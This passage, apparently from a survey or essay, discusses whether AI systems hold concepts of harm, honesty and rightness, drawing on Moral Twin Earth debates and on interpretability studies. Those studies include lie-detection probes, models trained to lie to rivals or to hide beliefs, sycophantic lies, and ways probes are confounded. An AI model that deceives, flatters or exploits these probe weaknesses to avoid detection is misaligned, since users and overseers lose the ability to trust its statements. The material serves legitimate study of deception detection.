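All these positions apply theories about human language to machines. In their 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever tried to make such theories less specific to people. Their 2024 paper considers the more radical possibility that AI systems have alien content, that is, concepts that no human has. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and traffic data to find out why people in a town are dying younger. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure as instances of a single cause that we have no word for. A system that writes in English could have such concepts too, since it might use our words to express them.

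What fixes a system's content could also be alien. A metasemantics is an account of what makes words mean what they do. Cappelen and Dever argue that the right metasemantics for our language depends on our contingent habits, and that if people ignored the history of names and refused to defer to experts, Kripke's and Burge's arguments would fail for their language. Models may have different habits. Cappelen and Dever speculate that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" may depend on how Common Crawl, a web archive used in its training, extracts and stores text. They don't accept every such proposal. Someone who claims that a pet rock says it is snowing, because of where its quartz crystals lie, has given no reason to call this meaning. Anyone making a serious proposal has to show that the contents they assign serve some of the purposes that contents usually serve, such as helping us judge whether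 a system acts and reasons well.

Cappelen and Dever draw a direct consequence for value alignment, the project of giving AI systems goals that fit ours. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. Nobody can give a system that rule unless it has the concepts of injury and harm, so they think we have to settle whether its content is alien before we can think about alignment. If the content is alien, they suggest looking for a related concept by checking whether facts about human flourishing determine it and what role the distinction between flourishing lives and other lives plays for us. The first check is too easy to pass. Raters' approval also depends to some extent on facts about flourishing, so a concept of approval could pass. The check would have to test whether the concept still follows flourishing when the raters misjudge it.

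### A wider role and what it costs

A role theorist can accept most of this by defining role widely, as Harman did. The role of a harm feature would then include the injuries people wrote about, the process that rewarded or discouraged the feature's effects, and what users do with the model's answers. The harm feature in the model trained on clinicians' findings would have a different role from the one in the model trained on popular preference, despite the models' identical weights, so role could still fix meaning. Two-factor theories reach a similar result by treating reference as a separate component of meaning.

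Including history stretches the idea of a role, because a role is normally what something does now. Once Swampman walks into town, he sees dogs, talks to people and drinks water just as anyone else does, so his present role is wide and ordinary. A role theorist must either add the past to the role and deny that Swampman has our concepts yet, or leave the past out and say that the two companies' models share a concept when people use the models in the same way.

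Whichever option they choose, activations alone are not enough evidence. A tester who wants to know what a harm feature is about also needs to know what text the model learned from, what instructions the raters had, what they could check, and how closely the reward model matched them. If present use matters, the tester also needs deployment records that show, for example, who acts on the model's advice and whether reports of injuries lead to corrections. A developer may have much of this information, but an outside tester may have only the weights.

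Identical models behave identically, so a difference in content that depends only on history can't affect what a model will do. The training record is still useful for predicting behaviour, because testers can try very few of the possible inputs and the record helps them choose which. If the raters couldn't check drug doses, for example, advice about doses is a good place to look for cases where the model responds to approval rather than harm.

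## Whether value words get their meaning differently from words like water

The liquid in our lakes helps fix what "water" refers to, and value words might work similarly. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed in 1988 that "right" refers to the natural property that regulates people's use of the word. McPherson, in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, explains that a property regulates a word if causal processes tend, over time, to lead people to apply the word to things that have the property. People can still be wrong about which acts are right, just as they can mistake another liquid for water.

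### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged Boyd's theory in the early 1990s with a thought experiment about two planets. On both, people use "right" when they decide what to do and when they criticise one another, and they normally act on the judgements they express with it. The property that regulates the word on Earth is maximising happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is maximising happiness within absolute prohibitions, including one on breaking promises.

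Suppose a doctor could increase overall happiness by breaking a promise to a patient. Someone from Earth calls this right, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth replies that it is not right. Following McPherson's reconstruction, the argument against Boyd runs as follows:

1. If Boyd's theory is true, "right" refers on each planet to the property that regulates its use there.
2. Different properties regulate it, so the word refers to different properties on the two planets.
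3. Words that differ in reference express different concepts, unless they are words like "now", whose reference changes with the occasion.
4. If the two speakers express different concepts, they are talking past each other.
5. But they really do disagree about the promise, so Boyd's theory is false.

Horgan and Timmons thought it far more natural to describe the speakers as disagreeing, and many of their critics accept this. People usually have the opposite reaction to "water" on the original Twin Earth. The two planets share the value word's practical role, the part of its role that connects it to deciding and acting.

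McPherson takes a variation from the philosopher James Dreier that tests practical role against causal contact more directly. Suppose the visitors have a second word that applies to exactly the acts that maximise happiness, but they never use it to decide what to do or to criticise anyone. The first word still seems the better translation of our "right", although the second matches the property that regulates our use of "right".

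Sinclair (2017) concludes in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* that the content of moral concepts depends only on what is inside the head. If so, it would be a mistake to give "right" a wide role, although harm seemed to need one. Two models with identical weights would then have the same concept of right, if they had one at all, whatever their training history.

### Whether planning can settle what "ought" refers to

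A shared role may explain how two communities share a concept, but we still need to explain which acts the concept picks out. Ralph Wedgwood argued in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001) that practical role determines this too. He models his account on "and", whose rules determine when a sentence containing it is true.

For the thought that one act, *x*, is a better thing for me to do than another, *y*, Wedgwood gives a single basic rule. Accepting the thought commits me to intending to do *x* rather than *y*, if I do either. He then asks what the thought must be about for the rule to be a good one. Sinclair explains that the rule has to meet two conditions. If the thought is true, the intention must be the only correct one to have, and the intention must be correct only if the thought is true. Together they give

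$$x \text{ is better than } y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \text{it is correct to intend } x \text{ rather than } y$$

The thought is therefore about whatever relation between acts makes the intention correct. Wedgwood later gave "ought" a similar rule, under which judging that I ought to do something commits me to making it part of my ideal plan. If the people of Moral Twin Earth use "ought" in this role, their word refers to the same thing as ours and they disagree with us about the promise; otherwise, they have a different concept.

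The comparison with "and" has limits because the rules for "and" lead from beliefs to other beliefs, and truth is the standard for beliefs. Wedgwood's rule leads from a belief to an intention, so he also needs a standard for intentions. He argues that intentions have a built-in aim, which is to choose what is worth choosing. McPherson thinks the theory's success depends largely on whether Wedgwood can defend this claim.

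Sinclair's objection concerns the step from a role to a property. He distinguishes eight versions of role theory for moral concepts and rejects six. He rejects four because they include links to the world outside the thinker, which he thinks Moral Twin Earth rules out. He rejects the other two because they link moral judgements only to other beliefs, and so can't explain why moral judgements guide action. It makes sense to reply "so what?" when told that an act is unpleasant, but much less sense if we accept that the act is wrong. The two remaining versions, including Wedgwood's, have narrow roles that link moral judgements to motivation.

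Sinclair doubts that such a role can make a concept refer to a robust property, meaning a real feature of the world. He builds on *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?* (Schroeter and Schroeter, 2003), which argues that Wedgwood's rule provides too little to fix a referent. Someone who understands "green" responds in some way to green things, but Wedgwood's rule requires no response to anything outside the thinker. A person who tossed a coin to settle what they ought to do, and then planned accordingly, would follow it perfectly. If Wedgwood adds a link to the world, he faces the Moral Twin Earth problem again. If he relies on a separate argument that moral concepts refer, their role no longer determines their reference.

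Sinclair takes this to support non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are motivating states like desires rather than beliefs about moral facts. On this view, speakers on Earth and Moral Twin Earth disagree because they have opposed attitudes to breaking the promise. But this explanation weakens his case against outside links. If opposed attitudes are enough for disagreement, people could disagree about the promise even if their words expressed different concepts, and step 4 of the argument would fail.

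A concept's role in planning also does very little to limit what people plan. Lenman (2010), in *Uggles and Muggles*, imagines the Uggles, intelligent creatures whose greatest passion is torturing a simpler species, the Huggles. An Uggle who thinks he ought to hit a Huggle harder plans to do so, and careful reflection never changes his mind. We would naturally say that we disagree with him about what he ought to do. Lenman argues that Wedgwood can't easily say this, because Wedgwood ties having the concept "ought" to rational dispositions that respond to what is really worth choosing, and the Uggles have no such dispositions. Wedgwood could perhaps reply that his rule covers only the step from judgement to plan, which Uggles take as reliably as we do. The Uggles would then have the concept, but having it would not be a sign of good values.

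### Two oughts with the same role

If practical role doesn't settle reference, two communities could use "ought" to guide action in the same way and still pick out different acts. Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, asks what we could say to a community whose "ought" differs from ours in this way. Suppose our "ought" picks out acts that respect certain prohibitions, while theirs, which he writes "ought*", picks out acts with the best overall results. They are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. We tell them they ought not to do it. They agree, and add that they ought* to do it, which is also true.

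We may still feel that a community that uses ought* instead of ought is missing something, but it is hard to say what. If we ask which concept they ought to use, the question already uses our concept, so the answer is trivially ours. They can ask which concept they ought* to use and get the opposite answer just as easily. Eklund thinks that anyone who accepts that such a community is possible must either believe in a further question that neither language can state or deny that there is one. If there isn't one, he thinks the facts about what we ought to do matter less than we supposed. Wedgwood's theory would avoid this choice because it implies that any concept with the right role has the same reference.

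Reference magnetism tries to show, without relying on practical role, that speakers on Earth and Moral Twin Earth mean the same thing by "right". It extends Lewis's reply to Putnam, that words tend to refer to natural properties. Mark van Roojen applied the idea to Moral Twin Earth in 2006, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson later developed it. The properties that regulate "right" on the two planets apply to many of the same acts. If only one highly natural property lies close to both, both communities use "right" to refer to it, and they disagree about which acts have it.

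This explains how the communities could share a reference, but not why practical role matters. The visitors' idle second word is just as close to the natural property as "right" is, so it should refer to that property too, yet it seems a poor translation of "right".

Naturalness doesn't help with Eklund's further question either. Suppose people in one community enjoy exactly the foods that contain a certain chemical, so that their word "tasty" picks out a more natural property than ours does. This wouldn't show that they have better taste.

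In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) grants that magnetism might give everyone's "ought" the same reference, and that we might know exactly which acts we ought to do. He argues that we could still wonder whether to do what we ought or what we ought*, for instance when killing one person would save five. He thinks finding out what our words refer to wouldn't settle this. In his view, only non-cognitivists who treat asking what I ought to do as asking what to do escape the problem, because settling what to do ends in an intention.

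### Doubts about the evidence

Much of this debate relies on how people react to an imaginary planet, Moral Twin Earth. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that these reactions are no evidence of what English words mean. Linguists rely on speakers' judgements about their own language, but nobody on Earth speaks the language of Moral Twin Earth. Our judgements would be evidence only if competent speakers knew, at least implicitly, what determines a word's reference in every possible environment. Dowell thinks people learn far less than this when they learn a word. The argument seems to weaken the original Twin Earth thought experiment too, since that experiment relies on the same sort of judgement.

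Others think a fuller description of the case would change people's minds. McPherson recounts a version by David Merli in which the inhabitants of both planets have finished their moral inquiries. Each group has what it considers decisive objections to the other's theory, and neither can make any progress in persuading the other. We might then doubt that they are discussing the same subject. McPherson replies that a community could also reach the end of its inquiries through effective propaganda, and in that case it might still share our concept. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses several critics who accept that the inhabitants of the two planets don't disagree, despite appearances. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend their use of the case against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to explain away people's reactions to it.

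These doubts don't undermine Eklund's puzzle, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to the case. They also don't undermine the argument that "so what?" is an odd reply to a moral judgement one accepts. But Väyrynen (2022), in *Practical Commitment in Normative Discourse*, doubts that this practical force is part of what the words mean. People can use the words properly when they say that they ought to finish their marking but have no intention of doing so. So can a lawyer who tells a client that he has to report a debt without urging him to do it.

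Väyrynen's conclusion is about words, and he allows that people may have concepts with an essential practical role. The word "right" might sometimes express such a concept and at other times mean "right according to my parish priest". So a feature that makes a model use "ought" correctly need not be a concept of what to do, since the model may have learned to use the word as a lawyer does.

### Thin concepts, thick concepts and harm

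"Right", "good" and "ought" express thin concepts, which evaluate an act but convey little about what it is like. Thick concepts, such as kindness and tact, both evaluate and describe. Honesty and consent are also thick, because calling a seller honest partly describes how she deals with buyers, and calling an operation consensual partly describes what the patient agreed to. Philosophers disagree about how much of a practical role, if any, thick concepts have.

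Harm is nearer to the descriptive end. A gardener can buy a spray because it harms aphids without misunderstanding the word. Harm to people usually gives us a reason to avoid an act, but a surgeon may accept a small harm to prevent a larger one. But harm isn't purely descriptive, because judging that someone is worse off requires a view about what is good for them.

Suppose we replace "right" with "harmful" in Moral Twin Earth. The Twin Earthers use "harmful" to decide what to ban, but public disapproval regulates their use of the word. They all approve of a food additive that destroys kidneys, so they call it harmless. We might disagree with them about whether to ban it, but "objectionable" would surely be a better translation of their word than "harmful". If so, a shared practical role isn't enough to make a concept one of harm, and links to injury matter much more to the meaning of "harmful"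 than links to particular descriptive properties matter to the meaning of "right".

For thick concepts, then, we have to ask about each part separately.

| Concept | What practical role could fix | What depends on facts about people |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | That it counts against an act, and how heavily | What the act does to someone's body, mind and prospects |
| Honesty | That deceiving someone counts against an act, and that honest people deserve trust | What the speaker believes and wants the listener to believe |
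| Consent | That agreement can make an act permissible, and that withdrawing it ends the permission | Whether the person understood, was competent and agreed without pressure |

Practical role contributes most to the meaning of "consent", because it links permission to what one person may do to another, a link that a bank's payment authorisation lacks. But the role the concept plays in a surgeon's planning can't make it true that a frightened patient agreed freely.

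Some questions are partly about facts and partly about values. How much a surgeon must tell a patient before agreement counts as informed depends partly on what patients can understand and partly on what surgeons owe them. Whether a seller who keeps quiet about a fault is dishonest similarly depends on what buyers have a right to know. A model could represent all the relevant facts about people correctly and still classify such cases differently than we do.

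### A classifier that is never moved

A system could label acts "wrong" as accurately as any person without those labels ever affecting what it chooses to do. Theories that make practical role essential imply that this system doesn't have the concept of wrongness, but one closer to "what people call wrong". On the versions of role theory that Sinclair finds plausible, having a moral concept requires at least a general disposition to be motivated by it, even if other motives often override it. On Boyd's theory, the system could have the concept of wrongness if wrong acts regulate its labels in the right way. Reference magnetism could also allow the system to have the concept.

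Wedgwood's theory makes the verdict harder to establish by observation. He holds that anyone who judges that they ought to do something has a general disposition to intend what they judge they ought to do. But a disposition can exist without being visible, as a vase remains fragile inside its packaging. A system might have a disposition to avoid acts it judges wrong, while a stronger disposition to follow instructions hides it. A tester would therefore have to observe how the system chooses without those instructions before concluding that its judgements never motivate it.

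McPherson, in *Unnatural Normativity?*, doubts that having the concept "ought" requires a disposition to intend what one judges one ought to do. He imagines Hera, who understands "ought" but perversely trains herself out of this disposition. She seems to keep the concept, because she can correctly judge that she has become less rational. The example shows that someone can lose the disposition and keep the concept. It gives much less support to the claim that a system could have the concept if it never had the disposition and doesn't treat its indifference as a failing.

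The verdict is more favourable for harm. A toxicologist who doesn't care about his victims still knows what harms them, and a system that never acts on its harm labels could have the concept in the same way. Zhao and colleagues found separate harm and refusal directions in chat models, which fits this possibility because a model can represent harm in one place and control its conduct from another.

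Finding a practical role wouldn't show that a system has the intended values either. A system would meet Wedgwood's condition if it reliably did whatever it judged it ought to do, and an Uggle would meet it too. The tester would also have to find out which acts the system judges it ought to do, and whether its concepts of harm, honesty and consent respond to the relevant facts about people.

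## Evidence from reading activations for honesty and moral content

If a model has a concept of honesty, something inside it should respond to the facts that make a speaker honest or dishonest. Researchers usually look for this response by training a probe to separate lies from honest answers. If the probe also works on new examples, that is evidence about what triggers a feature, but not about what the model infers from the feature or does because of it.

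A probe's success is hard to interpret, even as evidence about what triggers a feature, because lies differ from honest answers in several ways and the probe could be responding to any of them.

### Five things a lie detector might detect

Suppose a company uses a chatbot to sell used cars and tells it to describe one car's brakes as new. The chatbot has a service record that lists them as worn, and it tells a buyer that they are new. At least five things about this answer could set off a probe:

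- The statement is false. But if a mechanic had replaced the brakes that morning without updating the record, it would be true, and the chatbot would still have lied.
- The chatbot believes otherwise. If the record had wrongly listed the brakes as new, the same false statement would be an honest mistake.
- The listener expects something else. The buyer expects the truth, whereas a trainee who had asked the chatbot to play a crooked salesman would expect a falsehood.
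- The company gave an instruction to lie. A chatbot might also lie without one, for instance because lying sells cars.
- The chatbot intends to deceive. It could do that with a true statement, by mentioning that a mechanic inspected the brakes last week and leaving out that he condemned them.

Most studies that try to separate these possibilities score their probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a lie detector, this is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means every lie scores lower than every honest answer, so the probe has found a relevant difference but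 its scores run in the wrong direction.

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks answers. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested a probe with an AUROC of 0.936 that flagged none of 139 lies, because they set its cutoff to flag only 1 per cent of ordinary answers.

### The truthfulness spectrum

Researchers have disagreed about whether models have one general direction for truth or a separate one for each kind of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both, along with directions of intermediate generality. They worked mainly with the chat model Llama-3.3-70B and began with five ordinary kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics.

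They added two unusual kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user with an impressive biography had suggested a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, and compared these cases with ones in which the user suggested the model's original answer and the model gave it. For expectation-inverted lies, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so true statements counted as lies.

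| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | The same kind | above 0.95 |
| Definitions | Empirical facts | 0.99 |
| One of the five ordinary kinds | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitions | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five ordinary kinds | about 0.28 |

A probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each kind as the best single-kind probe. Poor transfer from one kind to another therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a shared direction, because training a probe on definitions doesn't favor the direction that would also work for flattery. Ying and colleagues also found evidence of narrow directions. After they removed the directions that worked across many kinds, new probes still did well on the kind they were trained on but mostly fell to near chance on the rest.

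Training that turns a text predictor into a chat model seems to move sycophantic lies away from other kinds of lies in the model's activations. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of lie scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models flatter more, but the training could also have caused both changes separately.

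It is unclear what the all-kinds probe detects. It can't be the truth of the statement, because the true statements in the expectation-inverted set are labelled as lies. It also can't be what the user expects to hear, because in the sycophantic set the model gives the user's suggested answer in both the lies and the honest cases. The probe might detect a feature for being straightforward with one's listener, which would be close to the ordinary concept of honesty. Ying and colleagues mention another possibility, that the general direction is only a sum of narrower ones.

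### When the truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates one of these ambiguities in a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. The prompt also assigns letters to the two answers afresh on each trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter the model is about to write. There are four cases:

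| Case | Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| B | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| C | Rival | 1 | 0 |
| D | Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on cases A and B, where the model is supposed to be truthful. Labelling the examples by the true bit or by the prescribed answer gives the same labels and therefore the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Cases C and D separate the two readings. A probe that tracks the truth scores C above D, and one that tracks the prescribed answer scores D above C. Any pair of rival trials that the probe ranks correctly by one standard it ranks wrongly by the other, so

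$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu used rewards to train the model Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the model's last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could therefore still be read from the activations, although the first score could suggest that the model had hidden it or stopped representing it. The second set of probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

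A probe trained on all four cases can't get this result just by combining the prescribed answer with the identity of the listener. Suppose it adds $a$ points when the prescribed answer is 1 and $b$ points when the listener is a rival. The four scores are

$$A = a, \qquad B = 0, \qquad C = b, \qquad D = a + b$$

To track the truth it must score A above B, which requires $a > 0$, and C above D, which requires $a < 0$. No value of $a$ satisfies both, so the activations must contain more information, such as the bit itself. The same reasoning applies to the all-kinds probe of Ying and colleagues, which has to rank true statements above false ones under ordinary prompts and below them when the user has asked for dishonesty. Adding a score for "this is true" to a score for "the user wants falsehoods" can't reverse the ranking either.

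The bit appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In one Gemma model, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying. But none of the models lied reliably in that version.

Identical labels also don't determine which reading a probe will fit. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials, as a truth probe should. With Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained on ally trials under differently worded prompts. Both scored perfectly on one prompt's ally trials, but on that prompt's rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A researcher with only the ally trials would have had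 no reason to prefer either probe.

### Instructions, intentions and role-play

Many deception probes are trained on pairs of examples in which the same statement follows either an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes, leaving out the last words of each statement so that the probes couldn't rely on whether it was true. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' scores, and the choice of facts for 2.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive.

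The result supports only a weaker conclusion, because instruction and intention occur together in every training example. The researchers also wrote the statements into the model's replies themselves, so the model may not have intended anything by them. In one example, they told a model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about a software fault before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would mean that it detects departures from the role.

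Lies that a model wasn't told to tell provide a better test. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports an experiment in which Llama-3.1-70B was given scenarios with a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another model judged which answers were deceptive. A probe trained on these answers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe can't have learned to detect an instruction to lie, because its training scenarios contained none. It might still respond to falsehoods and omissions in the answer rather than to an intention behind them.

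von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from obedience more directly. They asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets, then compared two replies. One gave 13 in round brackets, which is true but disobedient, and the other gave 11 in square brackets, which is false but obedient. All but one of the earlier probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B scored below 0.4 at ranking the true replies higher, and most scored below 0.2. The exception scored 0.000 on another of their tests, in which the model played someone with a false belief.

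Their main experiment used 8,916 answers from three models, half of them in the voice of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many probes did well when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character, but in that setup a probe could tell true from false by the prompt alone. When the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt, the score of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A new probe, trained partly on cases where the instructions required false answers, scored 0.976. This result probably doesn't settle the matter, because on the model Gemma 4, one of the older probes passed all their tests for confounding factors and still scored 0.171 on role-play.

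Better probes also can't settle a disagreement over what counts as a lie. von Klinski and colleagues count the model's false answer as a lie when it plays a flat-earther, because the answer contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie when the user has asked the model to play someone dishonest. These definitions give nearly opposite labels to similar cases, and neither quite matches ordinary usage, since an actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying. The first definition makes sense for protecting users, who read the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. But a probe that meets it detects conflict with the assistant's usual claims, which is at most part of dishonesty.

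Natarajan and colleagues recommend separate probes for separate kinds of deception, while the result from the all-kinds probe suggests that one might be enough. The two results are compatible because the all-kinds probe was trained on examples of every kind it was later tested on, whereas Natarajan and colleagues tested their probes on deception absent from the training examples. In their tests, the best single pair of instructions raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each test set raised it to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results.

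### Lies by models whose beliefs researchers checked

A model lies only if it believes that what it says is false, and researchers often just assume that it does. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie or conceal something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

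Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own. Some, for example, treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. They kept only answers for which the model's written reasoning stated the belief. Because they had also trained the models on such reasoning, they looked for the belief in new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The versions built on Qwen 3.6 used the intended gender in 78 per cent of these cases. This is stronger evidence of belief than a probe can give, because it covers what the model infers from the supposed belief as well as what triggers it.

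Probes did much worse on these models than on models that had simply been told to lie. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a standard instruction-pair probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" A separate AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model believes the opposite of its claim is itself a way of detecting a lie, so a test set can contain only lies that some method already detects.

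Al Zami and colleagues tried to separate belief from wording by comparing identical sentences. "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model knows the answer and honest if it doesn't. They first tested directions that run from a model's average activation in honest roles to its average in deceptive ones. One, built from roles about knowing and denying, flagged 88 per cent of the lies but also 95 per cent of the honest denials, so it was responding to the wording of the denials. When the sentences were identical, the three main role-play directions scored at most 0.721 on Llama-3.3-70B. This is within the range expected by chance, since 2.5 per cent of random directions scored above 0.733.

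They also built a knowledge direction by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, adding the same scripted denial after each. It scored 0.793 on the identical sentences. It also beat nearly all random directions on Mistral, where it scored 0.840, and narrowly did so on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. The lies and the honest denials responded to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question. Even a perfect knowledge direction would not be a concept of lying, because a model that knows an answer can give it truthfully.

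### The geometry of moral foundations

Moral content is harder to test than honesty because nobody can look up the right label. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, takes the labels from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgement to concerns about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, he trained a probe to separate moral sentences from similar neutral ones. In a small open model, OLMo-2 1B, all six probes did this almost perfectly at their best layers, though on very few test sentences. He regards detection as an easy test and looks instead at the angles between the six probes' directions.

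The average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26 at a middle layer, where a value near 1 would mean a single detector for moral content and a value near 0 would mean six unrelated ones. Six non-moral contrasts built in the same way, such as tense and sentiment, averaged 0.013. The moral directions are therefore distinct but share a component that isn't common to all contrasts with neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar pattern in two larger models from the same family and calls it a precondition for moral reasoning.

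It is unclear what the shared component represents. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and he leaves open whether the component is moral or just emotional. It could also represent disapproval. If most of the moral sentences describe things people object to, a single feature for disapproval would make all six directions partly align, and it would explain part of the success of the direction for care and harm.

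The six categories may also reflect the theory more than the model. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the moral activations without labels, the clusters hardly matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. He also did not find the theory's division between foundations that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and foundations that bind groups. That test was weak because six items can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible result would occur by chance one time in ten.

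Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. About 12 per cent of a typical dilemma direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with about 4 per cent for planes of unrelated foundations. He concludes that the model represents moral tension itself. This goes beyond the evidence, because the dilemmas were short stories and the other sentences were plain statements, and he suggests that this difference in style explains much of the rest of each dilemma direction. The results also concern only what probes can read. Even when he added noise to the activations, he measured the probes' accuracy and not the model's judgements, so steering experiments are needed to test whether the model uses these directions.

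### What reading can and cannot exclude

Reading activations is most useful for ruling out interpretations. A probe that ranks obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths isn't a truth probe, even if it was trained on true and false statements. Reading activations can also rule out the claim that a model has lost some information, as the probes trained on both allies and rivals did.

A tester could build the same four cases for harm by combining whether an act is harmful with whether raters disapprove of it, but would still have to recognise the harmful acts that raters approve of. Jayabahu notes a similar problem for lies, since there may be no labelled examples of deception from a model that hasn't been caught deceiving. A test that separates two readings also doesn't rule out readings that the tester didn't think of.

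A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In Jayabahu's game, pushing the fully deceptive Gemma model along the direction from which a probe read the truth perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Ying and colleagues found that pushing a smaller Llama model along most of the narrow truth directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, while pushing it along the general direction weakened that preference. Conversely, in Luikham's spontaneous scenarios, a probe at the last token of the prompt had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53, yet directions taken from that position were the most effective at making the model more or less deceptive.

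## Evidence from intervening on emotion, harm and moral features

Interventions can measure a part of a concept's role that probes cannot, namely what a system infers and does after applying the concept. Researchers keep the prompt the same, change one feature, let the later layers run as usual, and record which answers and choices change. A single changed answer is weak evidence of a role. In the cake experiment, a push along the harm direction changed the answer to one question about harm. If the direction carries a concept of harm, the same push should also affect the model's warnings and its predictions about what will happen to anyone who follows the recipe, but not its estimate of how long a cake takes to bake.

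### One swap and many inferences

The clearest test of this breadth concerns countries. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

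A small change to an activation $h_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ causes changes in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that converts the first change into the second. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \text{ over all prompts and all positions } s \geq t$$

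Here $t$ is the position of the change, $s$ is the same position or a later one, and $z_s$ is the final-layer activation at $s$. A model already contains a matrix, $W_U$, that turns its final activations into a score for every token. Combining the two gives the lens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The function "norm" rescales the activation, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. A state that represents spiders may promote the word "eight" in a question about legs, but averaging over many prompts isolates its general tendency to make the model say "spider".

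The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

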